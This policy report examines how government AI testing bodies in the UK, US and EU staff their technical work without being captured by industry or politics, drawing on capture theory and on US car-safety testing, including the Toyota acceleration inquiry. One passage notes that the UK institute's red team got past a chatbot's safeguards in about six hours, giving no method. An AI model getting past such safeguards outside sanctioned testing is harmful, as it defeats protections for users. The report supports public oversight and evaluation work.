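# How public AI evaluation bodies can build technical staff without being captured

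## What is capture, and why do testing bodies risk it?

Governments test many products that buyers and bystanders cannot judge for themselves, such as cars, aircraft and weapons. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies to test advanced AI models. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has a small center in the Commerce Department, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. All three are evaluation bodies, meaning public organisations that test products or systems, whether or not they can also regulate them.

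A public body is captured when it steadily puts the interests of those it oversees, or of a political patron, ahead of the public's. A testing body needs people who understand the product, and the product's makers train most of those people, pay them well and often hire them back later. Moritz von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI sits almost entirely inside the companies being regulated. A government that wants competent testers therefore has to draw on the industry somehow, and it risks capture by doing so.

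Testing an AI model involves designing the test, running it and judging the result. To test whether a model could help an intruder break into a company's network, the designers choose the practice network, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. Running the test takes computing power and access to the model, ideally before its release (pre-deployment access). Judging is the hard part, because if the model fails, the evaluators have to decide whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded with a better set-up, and then what to tell the public. A company that persuades the testers to choose a lenient design, or to interpret an odd result in its favour, corrupts the process and benefits as much as if they had falsified the results.

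### Four routes to capture

The oldest modern account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, giving political parties "votes and resources" in return. Most people now associate the idea of regulatory capture with this article, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it.

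Stigler's worked example is truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucking. Stigler reasoned that if railroads had influenced the limits, states with long average rail hauls should have looser ones, because trucks competed poorly over long distances. Data from 48 states fit this prediction. Each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks, after adjusting for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. Limits in Texas and Louisiana favored railroads more directly. A truck serving one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railroad, could carry only 7,000.

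A reappraisal in ProMarket, fifty years on, lists Stigler's sweeping "as a rule" first among the weaknesses of his article. The advice at the end of the article has held up better. Stigler thought it useless to preach at the commissioners who regulated the railroads. He wanted reformers to change the commission's political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". For an evaluator at a testing body, the equivalent reward is usually a job at a laboratory. An evaluator who hopes to work at one next year has a reason to be lenient at the judging step, but the evidence on whether people in that position go easier on firms is mixed.

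Officials can also adopt the industry's view when they have nothing to gain from it. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and traces it to identity, status and relationships, meaning that regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as their own kind, look up to or know. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up the new US consumer finance regulator. An executive from out of town introduced himself to somebody he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's existing government regulator, which kept a team on site.

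The psychological evidence for this account is reasonably firm. In experiments that Kwak reviews, people gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were formed on a trivial basis. Those subjects were not regulators, however, and Kwak grants that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided a regulatory outcome. Kwak (2016) repeats the concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause. The idea is still hard to dismiss for AI testing because, on Kwak's account, people fall back on trust and prestige when an issue is complex, the evidence is uncertain and the agency has little capacity of its own. Bank regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a new theory that famous economists endorsed.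 A junior evaluator weighing a celebrated laboratory's explanation of a strange test result is in a similar position.

A firm can gain influence through information too, even over officials determined to resist it. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wendy Wagner (2010) uses "information capture" to mean control through an excess of information. US agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how much they submit. Well-funded parties can therefore submit so much technical detail that smaller groups can no longer afford to keep up. The agency is then left with material and threats to sue from only one side.

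Wagner calls dependence on industry knowledge "information symbiosis" and treats it as a related problem. A preliminary study that Wagner co-wrote, on Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules for toxic air pollutants, counted the contacts on file before the agency published each proposal. Industry averaged 153 per rule, state and local regulators 9, and public interest groups 0.7. The count shows whose account of the facts the staff heard while drafting, but it cannot show on its own that the rules came out weaker.

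An AI evaluation body is more likely to get too little information than too much. Von Knebel extends the term to cover this, noting that firms may also hand over only selected evidence. A developer that grants pre-deployment access voluntarily can also choose which version of the model evaluators test, how many days they have and which records they see. Even incorruptible evaluators can run only the tests that these choices allow. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, since it controls access to its next model.

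The last route to capture is through the government itself, although most writing on capture is about industry. The US center is a current example. In November 2026, an Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center's officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to, although the center is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its previous director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

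This shows that a channel for political influence exists and that outsiders can no longer compare the center's findings with what its political superiors wanted. It does not show that the White House changed a finding. Unlike industry control, political control can bias findings in either direction. A patron might want to bury a bad result about a favoured company or emphasise a bad result about a disfavoured one.

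### Telling capture from friendliness

After any disaster, critics tend to find that the regulator lunched with the industry and to stop there. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the habit with an analogy. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel days before somebody murdered the father, detectives would look at the son, but no jury should convict on the quarrel alone. In their definition, capture means that the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. To claim it, an argument ought to do three things:

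- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in pursuit of the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence of motive cannot substitute for the last item, because every industry has a motive. Evidence of benefit cannot either, because a firm can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an agency's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss disagree here with Stigler, who held that one should deduce the true purpose of a regulation from its effects. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the truck regressions make railroad influence plausible but don't prove it. The on-site bank examiner's remark is weaker evidence still, because it shows a sympathy but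 not an effect on any decision.

The standard is demanding, and few cases meet it. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for decades controlled which airlines could fly where, but even there they find industry intent hard to prove. Experts also disagree about cases that look obvious. Shapiro says in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* that the 2010 BP oil spill suggests a clear case. The offshore drilling agency's inspectors in Louisiana had mostly worked for the oil companies, and one of the agency's employees told investigators that "they grew up in the same towns". Yet Carpenter and Moss count Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the same agency among the studies suggesting that observers have often diagnosed capture too readily. In their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they describe the weakness of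 the evidence as an open secret in the field.

Carpenter and Moss accept that insisting on intent will cause them to miss some real capture. That is reasonable for a historian deciding whether to condemn an agency, but not for someone designing a new testing body, because evaluators who come to share their former colleagues' assumptions can miss a danger whether or not any company planned it that way. The designer needs to know which arrangements make a bad outcome likely, and can act on evidence that falls short of proof.

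Capture also varies in degree. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. They add that capture can work by loosening rules or by imposing more of them on rivals, and they call the loosening kind corrosive. Corrosive capture is the likelier danger for a tester, and its harm can be hard to see because a lax test still produces a certificate that can reassure the public. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the federal commission that oversaw the industry because it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is evidence of what Olney predicted,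 not of how the commission behaved.

### The opposite failure

Cutting every tie to industry would close several of these routes, but it could leave testers without the knowledge they need. An EPA official, in an interview that Wagner quotes, said the agency brought companies in early because it would produce "ridiculous" rules if it worked from textbooks alone, as its staff did not "fully understand what the hell we are regulating". The official enjoyed the cooperation and was defending it, so the claim can be discounted a little, but the difficulty is real. Testers who have never trained a large model may design a test that any competent developer knows is uninformative, and may then report the reassuring result in good faith. In that case the public is no safer, even though no one has captured the testers.

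Isolating a testing body from firms does not even keep it independent for long. Von Knebel calls the choice between isolation and dependence a false one, and observes that understaffed regulators rely more on the firms they oversee for information and sometimes for staff. The bank regulators who deferred to prestigious risk models did so partly because they could not check them. A body that lacks the skill to judge for itself ends up relying on someone else's judgment, usually the firm's.

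### Ways of staffing a test

Highway safety, aviation and defense agencies have spent decades trying several ways to gain technical skill without giving up their own judgment.

- In-house staff work for the public body itself and can design its tests and judge the results.
- A contract laboratory is a private facility that the body pays to run tests to its specification, which calls for a "smart buyer": an agency with enough skill of its own to write the specification and check the work.
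- Delegation lets a manufacturer's own employees make findings on the regulator's behalf, so that part of the judging moves into the company.
- A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run organisation that works for a US government sponsor under special rules against conflicts of interest.
- A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee from one organisation to another, with a return expected.
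- A term appointment is a public job that ends after a fixed period.

Many agencies combine these, and the formal label can mislead. A contractor may in practice be designing the test because nobody at the agency still knows how, and a body staffed by permanent civil servants may depend on one company for all its data. Asking who controls each of the three steps is more useful than relying on the label.

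Capture is proven too rarely to be a basis for ranking the arrangements. According to another ProMarket essay, there is no agreement even on its warning signs, though fidelity to the legislature's intent is one workable benchmark. We can still ask two more modest questions about a testing body's record. Did its own staff keep the skill to tell a good test from a bad one and notice when a result was wrong? And did it reach and publish findings that the firms it oversaw, or the politicians it answered to, disliked?

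A testing body's published findings alone may not show whether it has been captured. A body that never published an unwelcome finding may simply have tested good products, and one unwelcome report does not prove independence. Cases in which a product later turned out to be dangerous are the most informative, because by then it is usually possible to find out what the testers knew, whether they could have known more, and who controlled which of their findings reached the public.

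## Who staffs the AI evaluation bodies today?

The UK institute has the most staff and money of the three AI evaluation bodies, but it has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model and fine its maker, but only about 40 people work in its AI safety unit. The US center has a fraction of the UK institute's budget and cannot require a test.

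These differences follow from each body's place in government. The UK institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers work with the center voluntarily, according to a recruitment notice it published in December 2025 under its name at the time, CAISI.

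The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

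The table gives the latest figure for each body. Several of the numbers need explaining.

| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Research body inside a ministry, no regulatory power | Part of NIST in the Commerce Department, voluntary testing | Part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act |
| Headcount | About 250 (August 2025) | No figure from CAISI or ABC News, which calls it "tiny" | More than 140 (2026) |
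| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure | Most of the 40 or so in the AI safety unit, plus some elsewhere |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million | €46.5 million, though perhaps not for a single year |
| Top pay | £145,000, except for senior leaders | Federal pay rules, no figure from CAISI | About €112,000 basic pay for contract staff |
| Nationality limits | Almost none for technical roles | As a rule, US citizens for civil service posts | EU citizens, with rare exceptions |
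| Work that goes outside | Research grants, a few one-off contracts | Shared benchmarks, biological evaluations | Risk models, benchmarks, assessments of models |

### Conflicting figures

The UK's AI Security Institute says on its website that it now has more than 100 technical staff, alongside teams for policy, operations and strategy. In August 2025 it said it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, probably counting only technical staff. The newspaper also reported £360 million in government money, which looks like a multi-year total, since it would last more than five years at £66 million a year.

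The New York Times and ABC News both put the US center's budget at $10 million a year. ABC News adds that this is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which is roughly consistent with the £66 million figure. People sometimes quote larger sums for AI work at NIST, but these cover more than the center. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) divides the agency's AI work among the center, an older computing laboratory that runs its own AI evaluations, and a programme that supplies AI tools to NIST employees.

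If the center spent its entire $10 million on salaries at the UK institute's ceiling, it could employ about 50 people and would have nothing left for computing. It can also draw on expertise outside its budget, because it chairs a task force on national security testing whose members include the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. Its own staff is still small enough that a handful of departures would hurt, and in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a plan to move three senior officials out.

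The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission promised. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later it had 100, according to Euronews (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not confirm a figure above 140 until 2026, in a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

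Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's headline figure of 36 seems to refer to the same unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times count from September of about 40. All of these numbers understate the enforcement staff, because the lawyers in a separate regulation and compliance unit also work on enforcement.

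A similar but separate figure comes from Fortune (2026), which carried a report when enforcement began that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Those are probably the posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for about 40 contract staff during 2027. The Commission made that hiring conditional on the 2027 budget and reserved the right to postpone or cancel it, so these posts can't be counted as staff yet.

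### How the UK institute hired quickly

British civil service jobs normally go to the winners of a fair and open competition, which makes it harder for ministers to give posts to their friends. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute obtained an exception.

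In 2024 the institute approached the Commission because the people it wanted to hire were among the most heavily recruited in their field and were used to starting work about a week after applying. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to except an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT, the institute's parent department, argued that they did, because the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and the rest of government lacked the skills it needed.

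The Commission only partly released the institute from the rule. It piloted a new "class approval", which let the institute hire a small number of people within limits set in advance. The limits covered the type of role and the method of selection, and every candidate had to go through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on its hiring, and the Commission monitored its compliance. As the reporting improved, the Commission widened the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it does not name.

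Open competition protects a public body against patronage, and a testing body that must stand up to its own government needs that protection more than most. Class approvals replace some of that protection with supervision by an outside regulator. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves only for directors and more senior officials (Pay Band 2 and above), so outsiders can't use the list to see who the more junior evaluators are or where they came from.

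How much time the exception saved is unclear. The Commission was writing about its own success, and it gives neither the number of people hired this way nor the time it took to hire them. The AI Security Institute now tells applicants for technical jobs to expect one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership, a process that few candidates could finish in a week.

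The institute also started with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, reported by Transformer. For technical jobs it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting still limits who can do what, since the usual clearances require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest level usually requires ten. But not every job needs a clearance, so researchers from abroad can often start without one.

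Pay was probably the smallest advantage. Institute staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. Part of a technical salary is a "technical talent allowance" on top of base pay, which doesn't count toward the 28.97% pension contribution. Transformer reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone earning that much would take a pay cut of at least 80% to join the institute.

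Many have taken these jobs anyway. The New York Times found staff who had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty", and Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, came straight from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. People who accept lower pay probably care about the work, which should make them harder to influence while they are there. But a tour of duty is temporary, and the Commission describes section 12 exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". Companies will still be offering high salaries when these evaluators leave.

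The staff can clearly do the job. In May 2026 the red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A month earlier the institute had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was holding back because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so its published results are a partial record of what its evaluators find.

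### Why the EU AI Office hired slowly

A technology specialist who wanted to join the EU AI Office in the summer of 2026 had to register in the EU's central recruitment database and then fill in a separate form by 8 September. The Commission searches these forms when a post opens. It may invite the "best matches" to a multiple-choice test, an interview, or both, but neither guarantees an offer. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal post in the same office and at the same grade, also lists a medical examination and nine months' probation. The first contract lasts one year.

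Companies competing for the same candidates can make an offer within days. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while waiting for the office to process their applications.

The July call was open only to EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, which shrank the pool of candidates before the test. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that there are very few European AI experts, and that the sought-after ones often move to the United States or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

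The Commission says that EU institutions may employ people from outside the Union under certain conditions, but Euronews recalls that the Commission's last attempt to do so for a prominent job failed. The economist Fiona Scott Morton, a non-EU candidate for a post with a say over fines on large technology firms, withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. An AI evaluator is a less visible appointment, but anyone proposing to hire an American to judge American models would expect the same complaint.

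National balance is a softer constraint. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires it and thought an unspoken political wish for diverse views was more likely. The Commission's notice partly supports his view. In it, the Commission encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but says it reserves no posts by nationality and recruits on merit. Transformer nonetheless reports that pressure for balance slowed the office's hiring.

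The pay scale is also rigid. Technology specialists join as contract agents in the top "function group", with a basic salary of €4,449.31 to €9,334.57 a month (about €53,000 to €112,000 a year), according to euemployment.eu's *Contract Agents FG IV salary*. That site is unofficial, but its lowest figure exactly matches the one published by AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which uses the same scale. Staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels can get an allowance. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

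Senior posts also stayed empty. The AI safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a digital policy official with two decades' experience (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). At that point, a year after applications had closed, the office still had no lead scientific adviser, a post concerned with evaluating general-purpose models. So for the office's first 18 months, the staff who had to judge odd test results had neither of the people best placed to settle disagreements about them.

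The office has hired some good people despite the slow process. It took on 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and another early recruit, Friederike Grosse-Holz, came from the UK institute. At least two people left the office for the UK institute in 2025.

The EU AI Office may find it harder to keep staff than to recruit them. Contract agents have one-year contracts that can be renewed, but in most cases for no more than six years in total, so the office will lose many of its most experienced evaluators however well they perform. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported in November 2025 that the office planned to add 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued a year earlier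 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

### Institutes built on existing staff

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up comparable institutes, according to The New York Times. Several avoided part of the hiring problem by building on organisations that already had staff. In 2025 France linked four existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Japan put its institute inside a government-backed information technology agency, and Canada runs much of its institute's research through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council. An institute built this way can start quickly, but its staff depend on the host for their careers, and it can be no more independent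 than the host.

### What already goes to outsiders

The EU AI Office has dealt with its shortage of staff partly by buying in the work. In 2025 it put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help in monitoring whether companies comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
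- offensive hacking
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation of people
- "sociotechnical" risks, those that arise from the way AI and society interact

A consortium led by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI won the first lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies, and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The other members include Nemesys Insights, the nonprofits SaferAI and GovAI, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical lot (*AI safety project work*, 2026).

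Contractors work on threat models, benchmarks and assessments, so they have a part in every step of a test, from the design to a first judgment of the result. A threat model sets out who might misuse an AI system and how, and so determines which tests are worth designing. The AI Office still makes the legal decision about what to do next. For cyber risks, the Commission can also draw on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos.

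The US center, CAISI, also relies on outsiders, but through research and data-sharing agreements with the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, the data company Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and several universities. NIST says these agreements give it access to private benchmarks that it can improve and share. In its recruitment notice, CAISI offered ordinary federal jobs and also invited experts to come as guest researchers or collaborate through nonprofits. In March 2026, NIST was still asking its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

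SecureBio (2026) calls its European work its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the US center. Few organisations can do this work, so sharing a supplier saves time and lets each government benefit from what the other paid for. But a flaw in SecureBio's approach could mislead both governments, and neither could count on the other's results to expose it.

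The UK institute buys in much less of its testing. Its own staff test the leading models, and it has more than £15 million to give to outside research teams, mainly for work on making AI safer. Its other outside contracts on record are small. One paid about £64,000 for a review of how the institute assesses risk (Find Tender, *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*). DSIT, its parent department, awarded £720,000 to an organisation to recruit the experts for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025).

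A body with more than 100 technical staff has enough people to invite outside criticism of its methods. The European AI safety unit is smaller, and its outside contracts require more of its staff. They have to specify what they want from the contractors, notice when a benchmark is too easy, and decide whether an outside assessment is sound enough to support a fine that the company will certainly contest. They have to do this while running their own evaluations, and most of the unit's own contract staff will be gone within six years.

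## Can a regulator buy its tests from contractors?

The EU AI Office buys much of its testing from outsiders and has a small staff of its own check the work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, works in a similar way. It has run a compliance testing programme since 1968, and private laboratories carry out all of the tests. The arrangement has worked well for crash tests and has kept carmakers at a distance. It worked much less well when NHTSA had to find out whether a car's electronics were dangerous, because the agency then needed people who could work out what to test.

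Congress set up a self-certification system for cars in the 1966 safety act, so NHTSA does not approve them before they go on sale. The U.S. Code requires manufacturers to certify to the dealer that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and forbids them to issue a certificate if reasonable care would give them reason to know that it is false. Each year NHTSA selects some vehicles and parts and has them tested to see whether the certificates were valid, according to *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office.

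Since 1978 the agency has also run the New Car Assessment Program, which awards cars one to five stars for crash protection. The ratings have no pass mark, and NHTSA designed them to help buyers compare cars and to push manufacturers beyond the legal minimum. The tests cost little by the standards of AI testing. In fiscal year 2004 the programme ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million, or at most about $64,000 a test, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. For model year 2025 NHTSA picked 37 vehicles to test. Their results, together with earlier ones for models that had not changed much, would cover about 87% of new cars.

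### One crash test from start to finish

On 13 January 2025, the contractor MGA Research Corporation towed a new Nissan Frontier pickup into a rigid barrier in Burlington, Wisconsin, at 56.42 km/h (about 35 mph). *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test* (Fischer, 2025), a 178-page report by MGA's programme manager, documents the test.

NHTSA had designed the test years earlier. Its *Laboratory Test Procedure for New Car Assessment Program Frontal Impact Testing* (2012), an older edition of the instructions MGA followed, specifies the speed to within 0.8 km/h, the temperature of the building where the car is prepared to within about 1.6°C, and the colour of the chalk on each dummy's nose. Each laboratory must also write its own step-by-step procedure and get written approval from an agency official, the contracting officer's technical representative, before testing starts.

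The agency also controls what the laboratory tests. It buys the base model of each car from a dealership, so the manufacturer cannot prepare a special one. By contrast, an AI developer that grants pre-deployment access chooses which version the evaluators test. NHTSA also supplies the dummies and the force-measuring barrier, while the laboratory provides the track, the cameras, most of the instruments and the crew. The manufacturer still has some say in the set-up. For example, MGA set the Frontier's upper seat belt anchorages to the position Nissan had specified.

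Under the 2012 rules on contact with carmakers, a manufacturer's representatives may normally visit only on the day of the test, with an escort. They get 30 minutes with the car before the crash and an hour afterwards. Laboratory staff may not answer their questions about the programme, and the representatives may not look at individual data plots until NHTSA has reviewed the plots and given permission.

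In the Frontier test, 16 high-speed cameras filmed the crash, and MGA recorded 102 channels of data. The driver dummy's head injury score was 414 against a threshold of 700, and its chest compressed by about 35 mm against a threshold of 63 mm. MGA finished its report ten weeks later, noting that the placards in the photographs show the wrong year. The report has signature lines for two NHTSA officials to accept the work. If a laboratory loses data, NHTSA can refuse to pay for the missing part. In more serious cases, the laboratory has to buy an identical car and repeat the test at its own expense.

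NHTSA converts the measurements into star ratings, and the contractor may not release anything until NHTSA has published them. Anyone can then read the test reports and check the numbers. But NHTSA does not publish reports on tests it declares invalid, so outsiders cannot easily see how often it rejects a test, or why.

Compliance tests work in a similar way but have legal consequences. If a car appears to fail, the manufacturer may examine it, review the instrument calibration and question the laboratory's staff. One of the agency's own engineers then analyses the data. The head of the compliance office decides whether to pursue the case, and if the manufacturer does not recall the car, the agency can hold a public hearing and its administrator can make a final decision. A contractor's measurement can start this process, but only federal officials can decide that a car breaks the law.

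A regulator that buys its tests can still come to depend on its suppliers. NHTSA's *Compliance Test Laboratories* lists 16 companies that hold contracts or held them in the previous cycle. Three can test lamps, but only MGA is listed for the occupant crash protection standard, from which the frontal rating test derives. Brake hoses and natural gas fuel tanks also have only one listed company each. NHTSA would struggle to drop any of these sole suppliers because it has no listed alternative.

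Some laboratories also work for the industry. The Transportation Research Center in Ohio tests brakes, seats and crash protection for NHTSA, and on its website it offers its services to "the world's leading vehicle manufacturers". Experiments on auditors show why it matters who pays a tester. NHTSA's rules limit the risk of bias in crash tests by leaving the laboratory little to decide. To favour a carmaker, the laboratory would have to falsify a measurement, which the raw data and film could expose.

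### What the agency keeps in-house

NHTSA's own laboratory, the Vehicle Research and Test Center, is on the grounds of the same Ohio company. Its federal staff do the work needed before a contractor can run a routine test. NHTSA's *Vehicle Research & Testing* lists research on crash avoidance and crash protection, a cybersecurity laboratory, and the standardisation of crash test dummies. A dummy is a measuring instrument, so results from two laboratories are comparable only if their dummies respond alike.

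The center also helps investigate suspected defects. A compliance test checks whether a car meets a written standard, but a defect investigation may start with only a few drivers' complaints and no theory of what went wrong. Investigators have to guess at a cause, invent a way to reproduce the problem and decide when to stop looking, which is hard to specify in a contract in advance.

NHTSA also needs its own engineers because good tests go out of date. By 2005 most cars were earning four or five stars, and GAO found that the ratings gave manufacturers little reason to improve and buyers little help in comparing cars. Pickups and sport utility vehicles had become much more common, but NHTSA's side-impact test still used a barrier shaped like the front of an ordinary car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, had introduced a taller and heavier barrier in 2003 after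 finding that intruding vehicles often struck people's heads in serious side crashes.

The contractors had run the tests correctly, but the specification they followed no longer matched the traffic. NHTSA was slow to update the specification partly because it preferred to change its legal standards before its ratings, and generally sought public comment on both. It did catch up in some respects. For example, the frontal test that GAO described used two dummies the size of an average man, while the 2012 edition put a small female dummy in the passenger seat.

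### Toyota and the missing engineers

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing the people inside. Investigators found that its floor mat came from another model and could trap the accelerator pedal. NHTSA had been investigating trapped pedals since March 2007 and had obtained a recall of 55,000 mats in September that year. After the 2009 crash it told Toyota that replacing mats was not enough. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles that October, and another 2.3 million in January 2010 for pedals that could stick. The total eventually reached nearly eight million, according to a February 2011 release from the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department.

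Many drivers and some engineers suspected a third cause, a software fault that might open the throttle and leave no trace. Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between pedal and engine with electronic throttle control, which uses sensors, software and a small motor. At hearings in February 2010, members of Congress asked NHTSA to study the possibility of such a fault, and critics complained that the agency lacked the electrical and software engineers to do it.

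NHTSA borrowed the engineers from NASA, whose engineering and safety center agreed to help in March 2010. NHTSA reimbursed NASA in full under a first agreement and in part under a second. The team in NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) had 33 technical members, including specialists in software verification, electromagnetic interference and the failure of electronic parts. The team was close to the size of the EU AI Office's whole AI safety unit, and it was studying one component, mainly in one car model, the 2005 Camry.

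The team could see Toyota's drawings, circuit diagrams and software source code without restriction. It worked through three kinds of evidence:

- **Complaints.** Of the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA received about all makes between 2000 and 2010, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. Complaints had not risen across Toyota's models when the electronic throttle arrived, but they did rise with publicity.
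- **Software.** The engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, which looked for suspicious paths and checked the program's logic against a model. They found no defect that would open the throttle by itself.
- **Cars and parts.** NHTSA bought six vehicles from people who had complained. The team exposed them to stronger electromagnetic interference than certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none surged.

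A more worrying finding came from a faulty pedal in a complainant's car. A tin whisker, a hair-thin metal crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected two signals that were supposed to be separate. This short circuit could make the car jump when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, and in some conditions a safeguard that should have limited the throttle did not engage. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle. A runaway would have needed a second fault with the right electrical resistance at the right time, and NASA found no sign of that combination in the six cars or in the warranty records.

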